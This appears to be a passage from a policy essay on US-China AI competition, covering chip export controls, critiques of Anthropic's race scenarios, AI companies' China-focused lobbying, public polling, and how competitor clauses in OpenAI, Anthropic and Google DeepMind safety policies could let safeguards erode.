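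Figures for chips inside China also leave out those that Chinese companies use elsewhere. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. US export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. Smugglers also bring chips into China, and American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to the country.

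China's chip shortage becomes more serious once a model is finished. China could have a model as good as the best American one but run far fewer copies of it. If the military and economic value of AI comes from millions of copies working at once, China could be several years behind in using AI even if its research is only a few months behind.

Forecasts disagree on whether the gap will narrow or widen. In July, analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow it within "weeks", according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. In Raschka's figures, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.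 These figures don't yet show China falling further behind, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it compares to "a country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028. The paper describes two ways the competition with China could stand by then.

In the first scenario, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centres to Chinese companies and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't get the capabilities American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI. In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys AI faster than the United States, sells it cheaply to much of the world, and uses cyberattacks to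 gain access to critical infrastructure in most countries.

In the second scenario, Chinese models trail American ones by about as much as they do today. Although Anthropic warns in its introduction of China "even overtaking America", China remains slightly behind in this scenario and benefits from faster adoption. A government worried about this outcome could therefore adopt existing models faster and strengthen its computer security, neither of which requires a company to drop a safety test.

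The paper uses the threat to justify pressure on China. It does not ask companies to drop any tests, and it warns that a close race would push them to release models without "prudent pre-deployment safety measures".

Anthropic says only that "it may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States acts now. It argues that an advantage in chips will compound, because computing power lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods, and AI will increasingly do this research itself. But the paper doesn't calculate how much longer the lead would become. It cites one study in which tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The United States already receives about seven times as many chips as China, and with that advantage it leads by months. Any increase in the lead beyond what the extra computing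 power provides would have to come from stopping distillation, or from AI research speeding up as Anthropic expects.

### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares Anthropic's confidence to religious belief and challenges seven of its assumptions.

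Ding begins with the deadline. In January 2025 Amodei had predicted AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and now Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding jokes that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away". The joke is a little unfair, because Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, which is consistent with its arriving in 2026 or 2027. But the deadline matters to the argument, because if AI takes ten years to affect national power, the United States has more time to act and export controls are more likely to push China into building its own chip industry.

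Ding's stronger objection is that the benefits of a new technology take time to arrive. Anthropic says a government could field new military abilities in "weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communication, transport and logistics. Organisations also have to change how they work. When three OpenAI engineers built a product entirely with AI-written code, for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's output.

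Cyberattacks are the hardest case for Ding, since software can spread without new factories or years of retraining. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Ding replies that the same work showed that many of Firefox's systems were already fairly well protected. One reader of his newsletter objected that he did not take seriously the possibility of AI improving massively in a short time. Ding does mention self-improving AI, but expects organisations to remain slow to adopt it.

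He also doubts that China would use AI better than the United States. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at about half the American rate, and he finds that China's armed forces share technology and staff with industry less efficiently than America's do. This weakens Anthropic's second scenario, which depends on faster Chinese adoption. But cloud computing is only one technology, and Beijing is now trying to spread AI.

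Ding is less convincing on safety. He questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer, citing the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger, but that finding concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the lead. In the same model, when everyone's capability is public, a longer lead allows the winner to be more careful, which supports Anthropic's argument. Anthropic also claims that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. This rests partly on a 2025 count in which 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. DeepSeek has since paid for an outside evaluation and did not review, revise or veto the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026).

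### What China says it wants

Chinese government plans focus much more on using AI than on building superintelligence. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for its AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. The targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party called for the full implementation of AI+ and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. It also called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

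These plans describe a country that wants to compete, not a project to build one decisive system. Anthropic reads AI+ as a way for China to win through adoption. The Chinese editor's introduction to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translation of an American report, gives the aims that China presented at its 2026 AI conference in Shanghai, which included helping poorer countries catch up in digital technology. Conference speeches are designed to appeal to foreigners, so they are weaker evidence than targets that ministries have to meet.

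Chinese company leaders are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. But at a conference in January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Executives have reasons to exaggerate both their goals, to impress investors, and their difficulties, because complaints about chips may help them get more.

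### Whether there is a race to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, rejects the idea that China and the United States are racing for AI that would give one of them a decisive advantage. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence that China is in such a race, and that talking as if it were could help start one. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before joining Anthropic, has told the Senate that the contest with China is real.

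Both can be right, because a country can compete hard in AI without trying to build a system that would dominate the world. China wants better models, better chips and stronger armed forces. Anthropic's paper, which makes a case similar to Chhabra's, says that the Chinese military has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But the same paper warns that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". If there is no finish line, a country that falls behind can try to catch up, so the fear of falling behind is a weaker reason to take extreme risks.

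Chinese companies' behaviour also fits poorly with a secret race to build a decisive weapon. Several of them publish the weights of their best models, which lets American researchers study and copy them. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) instead describes open-weight release as a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. It compares this to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. If the committee is right, this dependence is a real danger, but safer American alternatives would address it better than faster work on superintelligence would.

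The public evidence shows several Chinese companies that compete with one another and release much of their work. A state preparing to race for a decisive advantage would probably pool its scarce chips in one project and stop publishing the results. Still, open releases do not rule out a secret government project. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme from most outsiders. Anthropic also thought in May that Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models private, although Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

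### What a Chinese lead would let Beijing do

Anthropic's best-supported claim is that China would use AI for repression. Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and other surveillance on minorities in Xinjiang, and better AI would let them watch more people with fewer police. But China could do this with models several months old, so keeping the American lead would do little for people in Xinjiang unless it also kept the Chinese government from getting those models.

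Anthropic adds that China would help autocrats elsewhere. Ding accepts that AI surveillance is a serious concern but doubts that exporting technology makes countries authoritarian. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the existing internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. They see no more reason to expect a Chinese version to spread repression to governments that are not already authoritarian.

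Anthropic makes a more specific argument about cyberattacks. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, it says, the Communist Party could have used it to find weaknesses in American infrastructure before anyone had repaired them. Ding partly accepts this because Chinese rules require companies to report some software vulnerabilities to the government, but a study he cites finds it unclear whom the rules cover. Even a short lead could be valuable, since an attacker needs to get in only once. The defenders' best protection would be to find and repair the flaws first.

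The step from a lead in models to military dominance is the least developed part of the argument. *Red Lines*, the Center for a New American Security report that Huxiu translated, puts China 3 to 12 months behind and says its models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. But it says China has not widely deployed them this way, because of their energy use and slow responses. Anthropic expects AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials as well, so that a lead in one field would spread to others. It does not estimate how long China would need to stay ahead before it could defeat an American force.

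The United States' experience is a partial test of whether a lead of several months lets one country dominate another. It has led China by that much on most of these measures since at least 2025, and it had Mythos Preview before China had anything similar. This lead has not enabled it to dominate or disarm China. Anthropic would answer that future models will be far more powerful, so a lead of the same length will matter much more. That may be correct, but it is a prediction about what AI will be able to do, and measuring China's progress more accurately cannot confirm it.

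## How AI companies use the race with China in lobbying

Since at least 2017, American technology companies have told officials that China will win in AI unless Washington helps the companies or regulates them less. Depending on the company, they have asked for research money, lighter privacy rules, free training data, or tighter or looser limits on chip exports.

### Early versions of the argument

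The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Altman made the claim repeatedly, and when officials asked for his source he answered, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official who looked into it concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

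Futurism takes this to mean that Altman made the story up, but the official is not quoted as saying so, and Altman may have believed a rumour. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China did publish a plan that year to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But that was a public plan to build up an industry, not a secret crash programme, and a rumour was a poor reason to spend billions.

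In April 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help. According to the Senate's record of the hearing, Zuckerberg said companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition. He added that American companies still needed to be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites this as a warning against consent requirements, but Zuckerberg had just endorsed them and was arguing about how far the rules should go.

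A photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, which included a blunter argument in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". His deputy Sheryl Sandberg said in 2019 that China's big technology companies were "not going to be broken up". In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that new antitrust bills threatened national security, and twelve former security officials signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies. AI Now points out that Beijing was meanwhile enforcing antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent. That weakens Sandberg's contrast with the United States, though China did not break those companies up.

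### What Scale AI and OpenAI asked for in 2025

AI companies' requests became more ambitious when Donald Trump returned to office. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that the leading companies had stopped "begging for regulation" and were now promoting the policies they needed to grow and beat China.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America must win the AI war", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*. Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares the data that companies use to train AI models. The advertisement directed readers to Scale AI's letter *Win the AI War*, which made five recommendations. In the first, Wang wrote that leading technology companies put about 60 per cent of their AI investment into computing power,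 30 per cent into data and 10 per cent into algorithms, while the government spent roughly 90 per cent on algorithms. He wanted the government to spend more like the companies. Data and computing together got only about 10 per cent of the federal money, so copying the companies would at least triple the share for data, which was Scale AI's business.

Wang also wanted every federal agency to get its data ready for AI by 2027. At a congressional hearing in April he called for a "national AI data reserve", according to The Japan Times. He claimed in his letter that China's government spent about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use, but he gave no source. His other three recommendations concerned jobs, energy and regulation. On regulation he asked for federal standards for testing frontier models, so he was not asking the country to abandon safety.

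In March 2025 OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote the submission. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in it. The total is about 35, but it consists mostly of references to the "PRC" and the "CCP", the Chinese state and its ruling party. Lehane (2025) used the rivalry to support all five parts of OpenAI's programme:

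- Companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government would get protection from state laws on the security of frontier models.
- Developers could keep training models on copyrighted works under fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some uses without permission.
- The government would support data centres with tax credits, loans and its own purchases of computing power, and would exempt some projects from environmental review.
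- Federal agencies would buy AI faster.
- Export rules would keep advanced chips from China but make it easier to sell American AI to friendly countries.

On copyright, Lehane came close to claiming full necessity. He wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also asked the government to monitor lawsuits and intervene where important principles were at risk. Keeping fair use would save OpenAI licence fees and might spare it damages, at the expense of writers and artists. Lehane did not consider whether American companies could pay for the works instead. Paying millions of small rights holders might be impractical, but he needed to show this before claiming that the country would lose without fair use.

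His argument about government purchasing was better because he at least specified how much delay the safeguard caused. He wrote that security approval for cloud-based software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, and that there was no clear evidence that the longer process protected government data better. He proposed letting agencies test tools on real data under commercial standards, with a temporary waiver if necessary, which would give them access about a year earlier. But if the extra months don't improve security, the government should drop them whether or not China is competing.

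Lehane opposed state AI laws, arguing that they were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. That is plausible for a Chinese model that anyone can download, but he did not estimate how much such laws would slow American developers. He counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, but the count is weak evidence of delay because most bills never become law.

### Campaigns aimed at voters

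In 2024, California legislators debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urging Californians to contact their representatives. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance.

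SB 1047's effect on the United States' lead would have depended on how much testing it required beyond what companies would have done anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of the bill does not show that the warning about China worked. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* notes that opponents also relied heavily on ordinary economic arguments about innovation.

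Meta has paid for a longer campaign through the American Edge Project, a group founded in 2019. Responsible Statecraft puts Meta's spending on it at more than $85 million and says the group's advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The group has also fought antitrust enforcement, so the sum probably covers more than AI. Costigan's *Why Do We Need AGI?* describes several of the advertisements. In one, Edward, a coffee seller from Seattle, says that politicians are "creating unnecessary fear about AI that will only empower China". In another, the screen turns red over the photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, and a voice says that "China has a darker vision of AI".

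The second advertisement concerns how the Chinese government treats its people, and the photograph is real evidence of that. It supports the premise that a Chinese victory would be bad, but it doesn't show whether a particular American law would help China win. Edward does link American law to a Chinese victory, but without naming a law or explaining how it would help China.

In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. According to Transformer, it raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman also gave $26 million to a pro-Trump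 super PAC. These donations show how much the donors hoped to gain from friendly politicians, but they don't show whether voters found the warnings about China convincing.

### Opposite requests from the same premise

Anthropic and Nvidia both want the United States to win the competition with China, but they want opposite rules for selling chips. The table compares their positions with the one OpenAI took in 2025.

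| Company | What it mainly sells | Chips for China | AI models at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to its closed models | Tighter controls | Mandatory safety tests |
| Nvidia | Chips | Looser controls | No early restrictions on downloadable models |
| OpenAI | Access to its closed models | Strict controls | Voluntary federal tests and protection from state laws |

Anthropic (2025) sent its proposals for the AI Action Plan a week before OpenAI. It asked Washington to control exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the existing limits. It also wanted to lower the limit on orders that many other countries could place without a licence, then 1,700 advanced chips worth about $40 million, because smugglers might send the chips on to China. In April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) again called chip controls essential for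 national security. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, similarly argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts exports, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. A legislator who is convinced that America must stay ahead of China cannot tell from that alone which company is right. The answer depends on whether export controls slow Chinese AI more than they encourage Chinese chipmaking. The forecast that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 supports Anthropic's position for now, but Anthropic chose which forecast to cite.

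William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, thinks both sides of the export control debate are too confident. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he points out that strict controls on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption encouraged other countries to develop alternatives. He says supporters of open sales ignore the likelihood that some of the technology will end up in China or Russia. He considers neither tight nor loose controls clearly better, and prefers to rely on innovating faster.

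The companies split again in July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and the Trump administration considered banning Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Americans should embrace them, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*. On 24 July he promoted Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that software anyone can study and modify now supports much of the internet and the US military. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models but did not directly mention China. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia profits when open models spread because people who download them need chips to run them.

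Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not sign the letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that three days after the letter appeared, Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but did not support a blanket ban on Chinese open models. His proposals would make it harder for Chinese developers to offer cheap competitors to Anthropic's models.

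Companies have drawn opposite conclusions even from the same Chinese model. Lehane cited DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that the American lead was narrow and argued that companies therefore needed relief from state laws. Anthropic tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed the ability to test powerful models quickly, whether foreign or American.

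### Interested speakers who may be right

Wang wrote in his advertisement that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were. He had a business reason to warn about China, but he was right. DeepSeek had released R1 the day before the advertisement appeared, and even Lehane conceded that R1's reasoning was roughly level with that of several American models, though OpenAI had reason to belittle a competitor. That Wang was right about the gap does not show that the government should have spent more on data.

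Some companies also ask for rules that would cost them money. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic wrote that if AI systems proved to pose critical national security risks, developers "like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. Such tests could delay its own releases. Large companies can afford them more easily than small ones, so the rule might also protect Anthropic from newcomers, but a company that cared only about speed would not propose it. NonZero Newsletter, which criticizes Silicon Valley's hostility to China, describes Amodei's views as more genuinely ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's. But in the same submission, Anthropic also asked for two things that would benefit it: 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and AI tools in every federal office that handles text, images, audio or video.

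Emphasizing the importance of AI can also backfire. Anthropic told the government in 2025 to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset" and to restrict exports of certain model weights. According to Reinsch, the government has since imposed export controls on Anthropic's own most advanced models. Anthropic had supplied an argument for those controls, though it may not have wanted those particular ones.

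The critics have interests too. Transformer's article, which draws on research by its author with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, argues that Silicon Valley has overstated the race. It discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded think tanks that influenced Biden's chip controls. These ties would not all bias the article in the same direction, and it criticises some of the foundation's own allies. Readers can check both the article's account and Wang's claims against the original letters and submissions.

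### Whether officials accept the argument

Both lobbyists and their critics think warnings about China work in Washington. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that officials can get anything done if they "attach the word China" to it. Andreessen has said policymakers who favour regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, reasons that experienced lobbyists wouldn't use the argument if they didn't see it working. But lobbyists can be wrong about what works, and Andreessen has reason to advertise his own influence.

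There is some evidence that appeals to the race with China affect policy. Before the 2024 election, House majority leader Steve Scalise said that Republicans would not support meaningful AI regulation because they wanted to preserve American technological dominance. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Scale AI and the software company Palantir were warning about China and winning defence contracts. But ChatGPT also came out during those years, and the Pentagon might have wanted more AI without any lobbying.

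Officials do not accept every argument that companies base on competition with China. At least one intelligence official did not believe Altman's story. President Biden's 2021 order on competition rejected the antitrust argument, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. After Trump's AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed its support for faster permits and wider government use of AI, both of which Anthropic had requested. But Anthropic was still asking for strict export controls. The administration was already committed to building data centres quickly, so its agreement with the companies on that point is weak evidence that they changed its mind.

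### What voters think

Most Americans do not seem to want faster AI development, even to compete with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a national poll, published in October 2026, by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half felt the same about competing with China.

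The table adds results from Pew Research Center (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center and a Fox News poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* by Balara (2025).

| Poll | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ortutay and Sanders (AP-NORC) | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | Importance of US leadership in AI | 43% extremely or very important, 22% not too or not at all important |
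| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government regulation of AI | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| Balara (Fox News) | Careful development, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

In the AP-NORC poll, people rated each goal separately, so they could call both safety and competition important. In the Fox News poll, they had to choose, but the question described caution as a way to manage risks and did not mention that the country might lose its lead as a result. Some people who chose caution might have answered differently if the question had mentioned this.

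In April 2026, the polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters and found that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats or independents. The company had found similar results in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to preserve the American lead and slow China's progress. Swartz does not give the percentages for these questions, so the size of the majorities is unclear.

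Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, though few think the United States is ahead of China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 36 per cent said that China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent said that the United States was, 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 33 per cent were unsure. None of the published measurements of the gap puts China ahead, so many Americans hold a more alarming view of China's position than the evidence supports. The companies' advertisements may have contributed to that view, but they have not persuaded most people that the answer is fewer rules.

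These polls cannot measure how much the China argument changes minds, because everyone in a poll answers the same question. An experiment could measure this by randomly dividing people into two groups and telling only one that mandatory safety tests might help China. If, for example, 58 per cent of that group supported the tests, compared with 70 per cent of the other, the argument would have lowered support by 12 points. A majority of both groups would still favour the tests, but a drop of that size could decide a close vote.

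Legislators can also ignore the polls, and a majority leader alone can stop a bill by keeping it from reaching a vote. A company can therefore block a law by convincing a few legislators that China is about to win the AI race, or that a super PAC with $100 million will oppose them at the next election.

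## How competition loosens companies' own safety rules

AI companies often cite China when they lobby the government to relax its rules. In the safety rules they write for themselves, the rival is usually another AI company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. All three have included some form of competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard because of what rivals do.

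### The argument that someone will build it anyway

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives a similar reason for existing. It says AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

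In this necessity claim, the threat is a careless developer instead of a foreign government. The premise that someone will build dangerous AI is not enough to support the claim, because a careful newcomer can make that AI arrive sooner. Suppose the existing companies would have reached a dangerous ability in 2030, and the newcomer brings that forward to 2029, through its own discoveries or by making the others hurry. Everyone then has a year less to prepare, and the newcomer has to be careful enough to make up for the lost year.

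Anyone who thinks they are more careful than the current leader can also make this argument. OpenAI's founders made it about Google. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, partly over safety, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. There were now four leading developers instead of one, and in models of such races, extra competitors usually increase the danger.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This promise fits the argument better, because a company that only wants careful people to build AGI first has no reason to race against them.

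### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for any model that reaches a "High" capability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If another company develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it accepts three conditions:

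- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to prove this.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, singled out this clause. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

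Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The three conditions don't apply to this judgement. A careless release by a rival could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards seem sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards.

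OpenAI did protect one part of the policy from this kind of drift. To judge how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each new model with rivals' latest models instead, a very dangerous model might appear to add almost nothing.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another leading developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would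 then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the second, more demanding set of recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case it promises to match them. Both promises apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive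 cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the company may do less | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and at least one close rival may lack strong safeguards |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on rivals' risks |
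| What it must publish | The change, and information showing that its safeguards still exceed the rival's | A comparison with competitors, how it affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and Anthropic's efforts to get regulation |
| What floor remains | More protection than the rival provides | Anthropic's own plans, including protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as its present ones |

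OpenAI and Anthropic put the burden of proof in opposite places. If nobody knows how careful a rival is, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards because it can't confirm that the rival lacks them, while Anthropic has no duty to delay because it doesn't have the evidence that would trigger its promises. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation it is in. However, it needs approval from two bodies outside its management before it relies heavily on a rival's behaviour, while OpenAI's leaders can decide for themselves.

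The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had the loosest wording of the three. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted something similar. It did not say how many others would be enough.

### How everyone's safeguards could fall

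Suppose two companies each block 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and each has promised to stay more protective than the other. Neither can see all of the other's safeguards, so each underestimates the other's rate by five percentage points. The first company believes its rival blocks only 90 per cent, and lowers its own rate to 91. The second then believes the first blocks 86 per cent, and lowers its rate to 87. The first then estimates 82 and drops to 83. Each company thinks it has kept its promise and is only responding to the other, but the second had not weakened its safeguards when the first made its initial cut.

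OpenAI's requirement to rigorously confirm a rival's lapse would stop this spiral if the confirmation were good enough. Confirming a lapse may be hard, because companies keep some safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them.

The condition that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk can fail to protect the public even when everyone has accurate information. Suppose terrorists could use either of two companies' models to plan an attack. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if one company sells its model and 11 per cent if both do, because most terrorists would use whichever model they could get. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds only one percentage point. If both continue for that reason, the public faces an 11 per cent risk that they could have removed by stopping together.

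Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small, but the promise doesn't require it to stop. Under this promise, readers of its reports should learn about both the 11 per cent and the one per cent.

Different wording could prevent both problems:

- An absolute floor, such as a promise to block at least 90 per cent of dangerous requests whatever rivals do, would have stopped the decline in the first example at 90 per cent.
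- An outside body could decide whether a rival's safeguards had really fallen, since it could inspect both companies in confidence.
- Companies could measure every change from a fixed date and add them together, so that ten small cuts would count as one large one.
- A relaxation could expire after, say, 90 days unless the outside body found that the rival was still careless.
- Each company could promise to stop selling the dangerous model once the other had signed the same promise.

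The last of these addresses the terrorism example, where a minimum standard for each company might not be enough. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors comes close to it, but takes effect only when those competitors already have strong safeguards, so two companies with the same wording could each wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards first.

With an absolute safety floor, a company might have to withdraw a model while a rival kept selling a less safe one, and the public would gain little if attackers just switched to the rival's model. But if no company adopts such a floor, nothing in their policies stops safety standards from falling further once they have begun to fall.

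### When competition changed what companies did

Google had been cautious about releasing chatbots, but it changed its approach within two months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023, The New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take when releasing AI and to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical.

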